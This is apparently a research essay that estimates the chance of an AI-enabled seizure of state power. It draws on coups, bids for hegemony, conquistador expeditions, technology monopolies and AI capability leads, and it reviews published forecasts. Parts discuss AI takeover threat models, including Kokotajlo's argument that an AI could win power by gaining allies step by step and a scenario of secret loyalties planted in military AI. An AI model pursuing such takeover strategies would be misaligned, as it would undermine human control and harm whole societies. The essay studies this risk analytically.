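Ancient China had failed bids too. In the fourth century BCE, Wei was the strongest of the warring kingdoms until Qi defeated it. Qi then expanded until a coalition crushed it in 284 BCE. Qin succeeded in 221 BCE. That makes one success in three bids, and a longer list would lower the rate further.

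| Case list | Unit | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Europe | Bid | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| Modern Europe, counting brief dominance | Bid | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| China before 221 BCE | Bid | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Seven premodern and non-European systems | System | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| The same seven plus modern Europe | System | 6 of 8 | 75% |

If the other five systems that fell under one power also had two failed bids for every successful one, then six of 19 bids succeeded, or 32%, counting Persia's failure in Greece. Adding Europe's five failures lowers the rate to 25%. This two-to-one ratio is only a guess for those five systems, but some such correction is necessary because historians know more about successful bids than failed ones.

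Counting years makes the results for different regions much more similar. The table below shows how long five systems went without a dominant state. It leaves out East Asia, which had a dominant power from the start of the period studied, and the Americas, where the dates are too uncertain. The start dates are approximate and partly arbitrary.

| System | Period | Years | Dominant power at the end |
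|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–670 BCE | 230 | Assyria |
| India | 600–320 BCE | 280 | Maurya empire |
| Mediterranean | 323–168 BCE | 155 | Rome |
| China | 770–221 BCE | 549 | Qin |
| Europe | 1500–2000 CE | 500 | None |

The four ancient systems had four successes in 1,214 years. That is an annual hazard of 0.33%, or a 9% chance that some state would come to dominate its system within 30 years. Europe had no successes in 500 years, for which Laplace's rule gives a 6% chance over 30 years. All five systems together had four successes in 1,714 years, which gives 7% over the same period.

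Europe may just have been lucky. At the ancient rate, a system would have a 19% chance of going 500 years without falling under one power, so the fact that Europe did is only weak evidence that it differed from the ancient systems. Levy and Thompson's findings on coalitions are a separate reason to think it did.

The rate is probably too high, since all four ancient systems are in the table because an empire eventually united them. It also depends on the start dates. Starting the Chinese count in 475 BCE, when the Warring States period conventionally begins, raises the 30-year chance for China alone from 5% to 11%. This uncertainty is still much smaller than the gap between 0% and 86%.

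### Twelve wars in 16 power transitions

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which accompanies a book by the political scientist Graham Allison, lists 16 cases in the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war, a well-known figure that is easy to mistake for the rising powers' success rate.

The outcome counted here is war, which the rising power can lose. Germany's challenge to Britain before 1914 is one of the 12 cases that ended in war, and Germany lost. The United States overtook Britain without fighting it, so that case is among the four peaceful ones even though the rising power displaced the ruling one. The 75% rate of war therefore doesn't measure how often a rising power wins, or how often it goes on to rule everyone else.

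The denominator also differs, because Allison's 75% applies only to rivalries in which a rising power already threatens a ruling one. The figure may help someone estimate the risk of war between the United States and China. Such a war could make a seizure of power more likely in either country, since emergencies let leaders take on extra powers, but Allison's count does not measure that effect.

### The conquistadors as a precedent

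Bids for hegemony usually come from large states. In 2020 Kokotajlo instead used conquests by very small forces to dispute a common picture of AI takeover, in which an AI that starts out in a laboratory with few resources would need almost godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world. Kokotajlo argued that Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque had gained control of huge regions with much less than that.

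| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Beginning | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Main success | Capital fell in 1521 | Capital fell in 1533 | Key ports taken by 1515 |

The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. A revolt drove him out of the capital in 1520 with heavy losses, but he returned the next year with a much larger army of native allies.

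Pizarro arrived in the middle of an Inca civil war and an epidemic. He told the emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, then ambushed his retinue and captured him. Albuquerque had the more limited aim of controlling trade by holding strategic ports. His opponents had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo attributed these successes partly to technology, but doubted that it was enough. He thought it unlikely that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and sailed home, although they would have known the country much better. He guessed that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had acquired from earlier conquests. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for decades, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

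In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as largely a matter of persuading people to obey. A small force wins one battle, gains allies, and uses them in the next, so it never has to fight everyone at once. On this account, comparing the invaders' initial strength with the whole empire's is misleading, because most of the people who will fight for the invaders have not yet joined them.

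The argument was about AI systems taking power for themselves, which the standard question excludes. But Kokotajlo also imagined people with AI advisers fighting people without them, and a human faction with better AI could recruit supporters in the same way. The precedent is therefore also relevant to seizures by people, if the history supports it.

### Allies, disease and military advantage

The size of Cortés's native army makes his victory less surprising. By Kokotajlo's figures, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault on Tenochtitlán, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. At least 98% of the attackers were native, so the battle was between two native armies of roughly similar size, one of which had Spanish commanders, cannon and boats.

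The Spaniards also did not create the divisions they used. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall emphasised that native peoples had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs and sought out the Spaniards as allies against the strongest local power. He explained the conquest mainly by disease, native disunity and steel weapons. He also thought that Cortés's famous methods, such as capturing a ruler, were standard Spanish practice rather than the inventions of a genius. The last point fits Kokotajlo's view that experience mattered, but Restall's account makes the Spaniards look much less like a small group that overpowered millions.

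The role of disease is more disputed. Some of Kokotajlo's readers, citing Charles Mann's book *1493*, argued that epidemics had made the native societies easy to conquer. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés was well into his campaign, and that it killed his allies too. Tenochtitlan's defenders still had a huge army at the end. No epidemic helped Albuquerque. Kokotajlo still accepted that disease might have caused chaos that the Spaniards could exploit. If so, a moderate advantage may be enough when a society is already in crisis. That would lower the estimated chance of a power seizure in a stable state and raise it in one that AI had thrown into turmoil.

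People also disagree about how large the military advantage was. One questioner at Kokotajlo's talk suggested that armour Aztec weapons couldn't pierce was a godlike power. Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards had exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that the invaders had nearly been destroyed several times. If the questioner was right, the conquest of Mexico shows only that a very large advantage can make up for small numbers, which hardly anyone disputes.

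Outside the Americas, Europeans may have had little military advantage. J. C. Sharman argued in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that, before the industrial era, European forces in Asia and Africa were generally no stronger than the major powers they met. They survived by finding local partners and deferring to local rulers. The great land empires of Asia cared less about the sea than about land, which left the Portuguese free to hold ports and tax shipping. Ming China drove off Portuguese fleets in 1521 and 1522.

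Sharman's argument weakens the case of Albuquerque in particular. Albuquerque held a chain of ports but did not rule India, and he could hold the ports partly because the inland rulers did not think they were worth a major war. A faction that wanted lasting, unchecked control of a modern state would be trying to take what its opponents cared about most.

### Selection on success

Kokotajlo began with Cortés and Pizarro because they were the most extreme examples he knew. He then predicted similar stories from the same period, searched for one, and found Albuquerque within about 20 minutes. This tested his idea, since the search might have turned up nothing. But he was looking for successes, so he could not learn from the search how often such attempts succeed.

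Statisticians call this selection on success, or selection on the dependent variable. Suppose that 100 expeditions set out, five conquer an empire and the other 95 starve or go home. If historians write books only about the five, readers can learn how they won without learning that the success rate was 5%. Comparing the five with each other doesn't show why they succeeded either, because the traits they share, such as boldness and treachery, may have been just as common among the 95 that failed.

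Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He argued that three astonishing conquests by men from the same small region, within a few decades, are unlikely to be a coincidence. He added that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no comparable ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the conquistadors were just lucky, because it shows that something about Spain and Portugal at the time made such conquests possible. But the chance that a particular expedition would succeed could still have been low.

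The English East India Company could be a fourth example, one especially relevant to people worried about AI companies. In the 1680s it went to war with the Mughal empire, lost, and had to pay a fine to resume trading. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive conspired with Mir Jafar, the commander of the Bengal ruler's army, who held back his troops at the Battle of Plassey. Eight years later the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Including Clive's success but omitting the earlier war would raise the company's success rate across these two attempts from 50% to 100%.

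### A rough denominator

Someone at Kokotajlo's talk asked him whether any conquistadors had failed. He guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He noted that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same.

At least ten Spanish expeditions failed. Juan Ponce de León died of a wound after attacking Florida in 1521. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón's colony on the Atlantic coast collapsed in 1526. Only four men survived Pánfilo de Narváez's inland march of 1528. The Maya forced Francisco de Montejo out of Yucatán twice. Diego de Almagro turned back from Chile, Pedro de Mendoza's settlement at Buenos Aires failed, and Gonzalo Pizarro lost most of his men looking for cinnamon east of the Andes. Hernando de Soto and Francisco Vázquez de Coronado spent years in what is now the United States without finding an empire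 to conquer.

The success rate depends on which of these expeditions count as attempts and whether smaller conquests count as successes. Pedro de Alvarado's campaign in Guatemala, Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada's defeat of the Muisca in Colombia and the Montejo family's third campaign in Yucatán would add three successes. Albuquerque's attacks on ports, which succeeded at Goa, Malacca and Hormuz but failed at Calicut and Aden, need a separate row.

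| What counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three commanders, without failures | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Expeditions that reached the Aztec or Inca capital regions in force | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Albuquerque's attacks on five major ports | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Spanish expeditions, including the smaller conquests | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| Large empires only, with the ten failures | 2 of 12 | 17% |
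| Large empires only, with Kokotajlo's upper guess of 12 failures | 2 of 14 | 14% |

For a small group that sets out to conquer a large state, the 17% in the fifth row is probably the best starting point. Random variation alone makes it very uncertain. If the expeditions were independent, the 95% interval for two successes in 12 would run from 2% to 48%. They weren't, because Pizarro imitated Cortés and several later failures were attempts to repeat what the two had done.

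Small expeditions that vanished early left few records, so the true success rate is probably lower than the recorded one. On the other hand, a party that starved before reaching a state never tested whether a small force can overpower one. Leaving out such parties raises the rate, possibly to the 100% in the second row. A conspirator in a modern capital doesn't have to find the state first, which is a reason to give the higher rates some credence. But a modern state is likely to know much more about its domestic rivals than the Aztecs knew about Cortés.

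### Answer to the standard question

Bids for hegemony are about one state's power over others, while the standard question is about who controls a given state. Taken literally, the record of these bids is more useful for judging what might happen after a seizure. The history of states balancing against a would-be hegemon is evidence about whether other states could prevent the worldwide dominance that Forethought thinks possible.

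To get an estimate from this class, a forecaster has to treat a country as a small international system in which companies, ministries and branches of government compete like states. The chance that one of them dominates the others within 30 years would then be about 7%, the rate for the five systems together. This analogy is hard to defend because factions in a functioning democracy are restrained by common courts, police and an army, and rival states are not. Those institutions make a takeover harder to start, but a group that captured the army might find it easier to finish because it wouldn't have to build one. The 7% estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

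The conquests need a longer calculation:

chance of an attempt with a comparable advantage × chance of success × chance that control is lasting and unchecked.

History gives a rough figure only for the middle term. The first term depends on how far ahead one group's AI gets and who can stop that group from using it, so it has to be estimated from an inside view. The last term is surprisingly low for the conquistadors. None of the three held unchecked power for ten years. Cortés lost the government of Mexico within a few years, rivals murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the Portuguese king replaced Albuquerque in 1515. The Spanish and Portuguese crowns became the lasting rulers. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to zero successes in three cases, gives 20%.

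With a 10% chance of an attempt within 30 years, a 17% chance of success and a 20% chance of lasting control, the estimated chance of a lasting seizure of power is 0.3%. With a 50% chance of an attempt, a 48% chance of success and lasting control assumed to be certain, it is 24%. Assuming this is not absurd, since a group that had seized a leading AI state might have no higher authority, such as a distant king, that could recall it. Neither the 10% nor the 50% chance of an attempt has any historical basis, and the estimate changes in proportion to that chance.

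For comparison with the other classes, these two give an estimate of about 7%, with a range of 0.3% to 24%. The central figure comes entirely from the analogy between factions and states, and it is close to the 6% from coups in all states only by coincidence. A forecaster could reasonably decline to give any number from these two classes. The conquistadors are more useful as evidence against the claim that a small group must start out stronger than everyone else combined than as a basis for an estimate, because two successes refute that claim however many expeditions failed.

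## Estimate from monopolies on powerful technologies

Many scenarios for AI-enabled power seizure assume that one company or government has much better AI than everyone else for long enough to seize power. Past holders of powerful technologies kept them to themselves for between a few years and several decades, but most measured leads in AI are shorter than a year. Forecasters can use this record to help judge whether a lead would last long enough, but not whether anyone would use the lead to seize a state.

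### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. For those four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet it did not dominate the others. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when he had no atomic bombs, and the Americans responded mainly by flying in supplies.

One reason is that the monopoly ended before the United States had many bombs. It had about nine in mid-1946, about 50 in mid-1948, and about 300 in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. During the monopoly, it also had few aircraft that could carry the bombs and a much smaller army in Europe than the Soviet Union. American officials had also expected the monopoly to last longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb.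 On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, American intelligence analysts still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

The American government also didn't want to conquer the world, and voters could remove the president who controlled the bombs. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a more ruthless group would do with a four-year monopoly. It is better evidence that a group can own a decisive technology years before it has enough of it to win.

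### Britain's bans on exporting machinery

Britain tried harder than most countries to keep its technology at home. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) lists ten major laws passed between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery or recruiting skilled workers to go abroad. Parliament repealed many of the bans in 1824 and 1825 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843.

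The bans did not stop the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves patented in 1770, from reaching America. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and had built one in Philadelphia by 1775. In April 1775 a Philadelphia magazine printed the design of an improved jenny. More complicated machines took longer. Richard Arkwright patented his water frame, a faster spinning machine, in 1769, but William Pollard did not apply for an American patent on a version of it until 1790. Francis Cabot Lowell obtained the design of the power loom on a visit to Britain in 1810–1811, about 25 years after its first British patent.

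Lack of skill seems to have been a bigger obstacle to foreign copyists than the law. Somebody shipped a spinning mule to Philadelphia in 1783, but Hague couldn't put it together. Engineers who testified to Parliament in 1824 disagreed about what foreign copyists needed. The Londoners thought drawings from an encyclopaedia were enough, while manufacturers from Manchester and elsewhere thought only a full-size machine would do. In *Damming the Flood* (1977), Jeremy concluded that the bans had become contradictory and impossible to enforce.

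Britain remained the leading industrial power for decades after foreigners had copied these machines, because it had more of them and more people who could improve them. A leader can stay ahead long after losing its monopoly, so the estimate depends on whether a conspirator needs a monopoly or only a lead. Someone planning to hack an army's robots may need a capability that the defenders lack entirely. In that case, the relevant period is how long the defenders take to get it too.

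### Standard Oil, AT&T and IBM

Some firms have dominated an industry for longer than the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Some of the dates below are approximate because they depend on what market share counts as dominance.

| Holder | Period | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, spinning jenny | 1770–1775 | 5 years | A British emigrant built one |
| Britain, water frame | 1769–1790 | 21 years | Americans copied the design |
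| Bell company, telephone patents | 1876–1894 | 18 years | The patents expired |
| Standard Oil, American oil refining | About 1880–1911 | 30 years | The Supreme Court broke up the firm |
| United States, atomic bomb | 1945–1949 | 4 years | The Soviet Union built one |
| AT&T, American telephone network | 1920s–1984 | 60 years | An antitrust settlement broke up the firm |
| IBM, mainframe computers | About 1960–1985 | 25 years | Cheaper, smaller computers |

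The firms with the longest periods did not have exclusive use of a technology. Other companies could refine oil, and IBM was not the first to sell a commercial computer. Standard Oil and IBM relied on scale and on customers who found it costly to switch, and the government allowed AT&T to be a monopoly for much of its history. Courts and regulators could take such advantages away, and did in two of these cases. None of the firms could overrule the state, so their decades of market dominance do not imply decades of the kind of power an AI company would need for a coup.

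These are also famous monopolies, which people remember because they lasted. *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) avoids some of this selection bias by measuring how long 46 major new products were on sale in the United States before competitors entered. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attributed most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and some of it to growing markets.

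### How quickly technologies spread between countries

The trend is similar between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Comin and Hobijn inferred each adoption date from how the technology's use grew, since growth is steep soon after a technology arrives and then flattens. In the 2008 version of the paper, a technology invented ten years later than another spread 4.3 years faster. This acceleration was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet.

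*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies. The average lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Some recent technologies spread slowly, though. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37.

The average adoption lag across more than a hundred countries overstates how long a monopoly lasts, because one capable rival is enough to end it. In the data that Fink and colleagues used, the average lag was 41 years, but a tenth of the lags were seven years or less. Even seven years may be an overestimate for a technology that rivals badly want. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

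In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the speed at which a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. Britain completed the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany launched a comparable ship in 1908. Aircraft carriers also required new ways of fighting, and the United States has had by far the strongest carrier fleet since the Second World War. If Horowitz is right, a rival developer might match an AI model within months, but a rival army might take years to use one well. The same delay would affect a conspirator who had to build an AI-run force from nothing.

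In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters much for national power. He argues that the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies, which change production across most of the economy, were those that spread them widely. For example, Germany led in the chemical industry before 1914, but the United States overtook the other powers by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. On this view, a lead confined to one laboratory gives little advantage until thousands of firms use the technology, and by then many other people have access to it.

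Ding's argument applies better to economic competition over decades than to a coup. A group trying to seize a capital city does not have to raise the productivity of the whole economy, and a few exclusive uses of AI might be enough. His evidence makes worldwide dominance through an AI lead look harder, but is much less relevant to whether a group could seize the leading state.

### AI leads in 2026

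The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its May 2026 figures, the company with the best publicly available model changed four times between November 2025 and March 2026, from OpenAI to Google and back twice. One of Google's leads lasted two weeks. The margins of error overlap, so the exact number of changes is unreliable, but no company had a long lead. By late May, OpenAI's best score was 159, against 155 to 157 for Google, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's best score had been rising by about a point a month, so the other three were about three or four months behind.

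Chinese developers have been further behind. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, their models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap may since have shrunk. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it published results in which the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Developers may choose tests that favor their own models.

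Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a company can deny a capability to everyone else. Epoch AI estimated that they were four months behind the best closed models on average from January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The gap on private tests is probably closer to the real one, because developers can prepare for public tests, even unintentionally.

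Comparisons of released models miss any lead that a company keeps to itself. According to a forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, Anthropic already had its Mythos model internally in February 2026, and the gap between US and Chinese models was under two months for released models but about six months if Mythos counted. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use in June, about four months after it reportedly had Mythos. A hidden lead is more useful to a conspirator than a public lead of the same length, because the people who might respond don't know about it.

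### Turning a duration into a probability

Let m be the average length of a lead and t the time somebody needs to use it. If a lead is equally likely to end in any month, however long it has already lasted, the chance that it outlasts t is

exp(−t/m).

If the average lead lasts four years, as the nuclear monopoly did, a given lead has a 61% chance of lasting the two years that a plan to seize power might need. The chance falls to 2% if the average is six months. The table applies the formula to other averages.

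| Average length of lead | Outlasts 1 month | Outlasts 6 months | Outlasts 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open models behind closed ones) | 78% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 7 months (Chinese models behind American ones) | 87% | 42% | 3% |
| 3.4 years (new products, 1967–1986) | 98% | 86% | 56% |
| 33 years (new products around 1900) | Over 99% | 98% | 94% |

The time needed to take control matters as much as the length of the lead, because the formula depends only on their ratio. A group that could hack its way to control within a month would probably keep even a short lead for long enough. A group that had to build factories and then robots would probably lose its lead before it could take control.

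The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. If the gap between American and Chinese models followed this pattern and averaged seven months, more than two-fifths of gaps would be shorter than four months. Epoch AI found none that short, which suggests that AI gaps vary less than the formula implies and that very long ones are rarer.

However, the formula covers only one lead, and a new one may begin whenever the last one ends. A dangerous period of five years would have room for about ten leads averaging six months. If each had an independent 2% chance of lasting two years, the chance that at least one did would be 17%. The leads may not be independent, since whatever makes one short probably shortens the next.

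### Whether AI that does AI research changes the pattern

All of these durations come from periods when people did most of the research. Forethought thinks the leading project could gain a huge advantage over its rivals once AI surpasses human experts at AI research.

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its rival when its systems become able to automate its research, and this makes its progress five times faster. In the six months before the rival reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old speed. If the rival then speeds up by the same factor, it still reaches each level six months after the leader, but the gap in ability has grown from six months of progress at the old speed to 30 months.

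The time needed to use a lead might shrink too. Forethought expects AI systems that could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, with millions of copies working at once. Suppose this cut the time needed for a seizure from two years to one month. In a reference class where leads average six months, the chance of a lead lasting long enough would then rise from 2% to 85%. This changes the result more than any plausible revision of the historical averages would.

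The leader may not pull away like this. Rivals can hire its researchers, steal its models or train their own systems on its outputs (distillation). A stolen model is also easier to use than the spinning mule that Hague couldn't assemble, although the thief needs enough computers to run it. Some work would remain slow, since robots and weapons need factories, materials and physical tests. If research runs into diminishing returns, a fivefold increase in effort will increase progress by much less than fivefold.

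The difference in computing power could support either side. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet the gaps between models have stayed at months, so followers have somehow made up for having less computing power. But when AI systems do the research, more computers also mean more researchers, so followers may find it harder to make up the difference.

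The gaps measured so far do not show the leaders pulling away. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag behind rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, which could easily be noise. These gaps are only weak evidence about what happens after full automation. It seems reasonable to expect short calendar leads by default but allow some chance of a much longer one, especially if the leader can hide its progress or sabotage its rivals.

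Even a small chance of long leads matters. If a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that leads will average six months and a 10% chance that they will average four years, the chance that a lead lasts two years is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 61% = 8%.

About three-quarters of that comes from the less likely case. Knowing more about whether automated research will extend today's gaps would therefore improve the estimate more than measuring those gaps more precisely.

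### Answer to the standard question

We cannot answer the standard question from this class alone, because a lead that lasts long enough is only one requirement. Somebody must also gain the lead, use it to try to seize the state, succeed, and keep unchecked control for ten years. Counting seizures directly does not settle the question either. None of the seven holders in the table of monopolies seized a state, so Laplace's rule gives the next holder an 11% chance of seizing one, but a longer list of technologies would lower that figure.

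A fair estimate for the link itself is 8%, with a range of 2% to 85%. Both ends of the range assume an average lead of six months, but the low end assumes a plan that needs two years and the high end assumes one that needs a month. If the remaining links had a combined chance of 10% within 30 years, the answer to the standard question would be about 0.8%, with a range of 0.2% to 8.5%. The 10% is an assumption chosen to show the scale and has no historical basis.

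Even a well-supported estimate would cover only seizures that depend on having better AI than everyone else. It would exclude, for example, a coup by a president with a personally loyal robot army, which could rely on technology that every other country also has.

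## Compare the estimates on one scale

Four of the reference classes give central estimates between 1% and 7%, which are much closer together than their raw records. The two classes marked with an asterisk in the table below cover only one step in a sequence of events, so their estimates also depend on guesses about the other steps.

| Class | Cases | Denominator | Annual rate of the event counted | Answer to the standard question | Main assumption |
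|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups in all states | 245 successful coups | 12,000 country-years | 2.0% | 6% (2% to 17%) | A tenth to three-tenths of successful coups bring lasting, unchecked control |
| Coups in rich democracies | No successful coups | 1,850 country-years | 0.05%, by Laplace's rule | 1% (0.2% to 5%) | More than half of successful seizures would last |
| Elected leaders who dismantle checks | 5 episodes of decline in the West | 700 country-years | 0.7% | 3% (0.2% to 12%) | A third of lasting takeovers leave the leader unchecked |
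| Bids for hegemony | 4 systems that fell under one power | 1,714 years across five systems | 0.23% | 7% | Factions in a country compete as rival states do |
| Conquests by small groups* | 2 conquests of large empires | 12 expeditions | None | 17% that an attempt succeeds; 0.3% to 24% for the whole chain | The chance of an attempt is 10% to 50% |
| Monopolies on powerful technologies* | Past monopolies and recent AI leads | One lead | None | 8% that a lead lasts long enough; 0.8% (0.2% to 8.5%) for the whole chain | The other links have a combined chance of 10% |

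The first two rows both estimate the risk of a coup, so a forecaster has to choose between them or average them. The second and third rows cover mostly different routes to power, so their estimates can be added, which gives about 4%, minus a little for overlap. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson also used different precedents for each route. He compared AI-enabled military coups with the coups of the twentieth century, and the removal of checks on power with Venezuela and Hungary. For a group that builds its own forces, he pointed to new weapons such as the longbow, which helped a small English army win at Agincourt.

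### Where the swing comes from

Each row of the next table changes one choice and holds the others fixed. All the figures are chances over 30 years.

| Choice changed | Held fixed | Low | High | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class: rich democracies or all states | A successful coup, Laplace's rule | 1.6% | 46% | 29 |
| Event: lasting, unchecked control or any coup attempt | All states since 1950 | 6% | 71% | 12 |
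| Statistical rule: Jeffreys prior or 95% upper bound | No successful coups in 1,850 country-years | 0.8% | 4.8% | 6 |
| Denominator: country-years since 2003 or since 1950 | A successful coup in all states | 20% | 46% | 2 |

The choice of reference class matters most in this comparison. The central estimates for the two coup classes differ only sixfold because the 6% is based on counting about a tenth of successful coups, while the 1% for rich democracies is based on counting more than half. Using different shares is defensible, since a coup in a rich democracy always overthrows an elected government and most coups elsewhere do not, but it is a matter of judgement. Counting a tenth in both classes would lower the estimate for rich democracies to 0.16%.

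The definition of the event can matter even more than the reference class. In Treisman's survival models for the United States, changing only the dataset that defines democratic failure moves the 30-year risk from 17% to 0.0006%. Whether attempts count can also decide how a forecast resolves. In Metaculus' *Will the Coup-o-meter enter "Attempted Coup" or "Coup" territory* (2020), users of the forecasting site gave a 9% chance that a gauge of events in the United States would reach either level by February 2021. The question resolved as "yes" on 6 January, but one about successful coups would have resolved as "no".

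The ratios can't be multiplied together, because the choices interact. The choice of statistical rule changes the estimate sixfold when a class has no cases, but hardly at all when it has 245.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski put the chance that either side would refuse to respect an American election result at 1 in 1.8 million elections. *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post from the 2020 election campaign, disputed that figure. Within months, a losing president tried to overturn an election result. The post counted 1,076 years in which democracies at least 50 years old had survived. Laplace's rule gives a 0.1% annual risk from this record, or 3.7% if the sample size is the number of old democracies, 25. Because neighbouring years are not independent, the post used a range between the two, 0.2% to 1% a year, which is 6% to 26% over 30 years.

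However, the 3.7% is better read as the chance of failing at some point in 43 years rather than in a single year, because the 25 democracies had survived for an average of 43 years after turning 50. That is about 0.09% a year, almost the same as the estimate from 1,076 separate years. Clustering makes the estimate less certain, but it does not justify raising the central figure tenfold.

A similar mistake exaggerates the effect of the class in a post on the blog Applied Divinity Studies (2020), which used five classes to estimate the chance that the American regime would collapse within four years. The estimates ranged from 1.7% (one secession in 58 presidential elections) to 16% (32 civil wars in 195 countries). But the 16% counts wars under way at one moment, many of which had lasted for years, while the question is about wars that begin within four years. The other four estimates range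 only from 1.7% to 3%. Changing the start date for one of those classes, independence referendums, moved its rate from 1.1% to 4.1%, so the choice of denominator mattered more here than the choice among the four classes.

### Published estimates

Davidson has said at least twice that the chance of a power seizure in the United States is 10% over 30 years. The first time was in the July 2025 interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished. Asked there about five years, he gave no number but said he couldn't rule out a sequence in which AI research is automated in three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and a seizure follows within another year.

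In August 2025, on AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson again said 10%, this time without a time limit, and called the number "very made up". He thought several conditions were fairly likely, including that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want more influence. He suggested 40% for each of two further steps. Someone would have to do something as flagrant as planting a secret loyalty before the world put checks in place, and the plan would then have to work, which might mean getting that loyalty into a complicated military system.

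Two steps with a 40% chance each have a combined chance of 16%, so reaching 10% requires a further discount. If the fairly likely conditions had a combined chance of about 60%, the result would be close to 10%. Davidson also noted that a seizure could come from either a company or the government, which would raise the estimate. If each route had a 16% chance and the two were independent, the total would be 29%. Davidson's 10% is at the low end of the 10% to 30% range this calculation supports.

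Other forecasters have mostly answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. A forum post, *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), collects forecasts as of 8 October 2025. Two more figures come from the Metaculus question *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index* and a small play-money market, *Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?*

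| Forecasters | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI expert, 2026 | If AI progress is rapid, two of eight large democracies become authoritarian by 2040 | About 25% |
| Manifold, October 2025 | The United States is not a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term, by V-Dem's measure | 39% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | The United States is not a democracy by 2030 | 25% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Trump is in power beyond 2028 | 3% |
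| Metaculus, undated | The United States scores below 7 out of 10 on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index by 2040 | 30% |
| Play-money market, undated | The United States meets two of six criteria for dictatorship by 2100 | 26% |

The three forecasts from October 2025 concern the same country over similar periods but range from 3% to 39%. The highest forecast has the least demanding criteria. Nord and colleagues have since stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy, although nobody there has lasting, unchecked control. The market on dictatorship by 2100 is also easier to satisfy than its title suggests. Suspending presidential term limits for any length of time meets one criterion, and letting the president pass laws without Congress meets another.

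Prices for unlikely events can be too high as well. A former top trader on Manifold, commenting on the collection, pointed out that correcting such a price ties up money for years. Someone who thinks an event priced at 5% has a 1% chance must stake 95 cents until the market closes to gain 5 cents, so few people bother.

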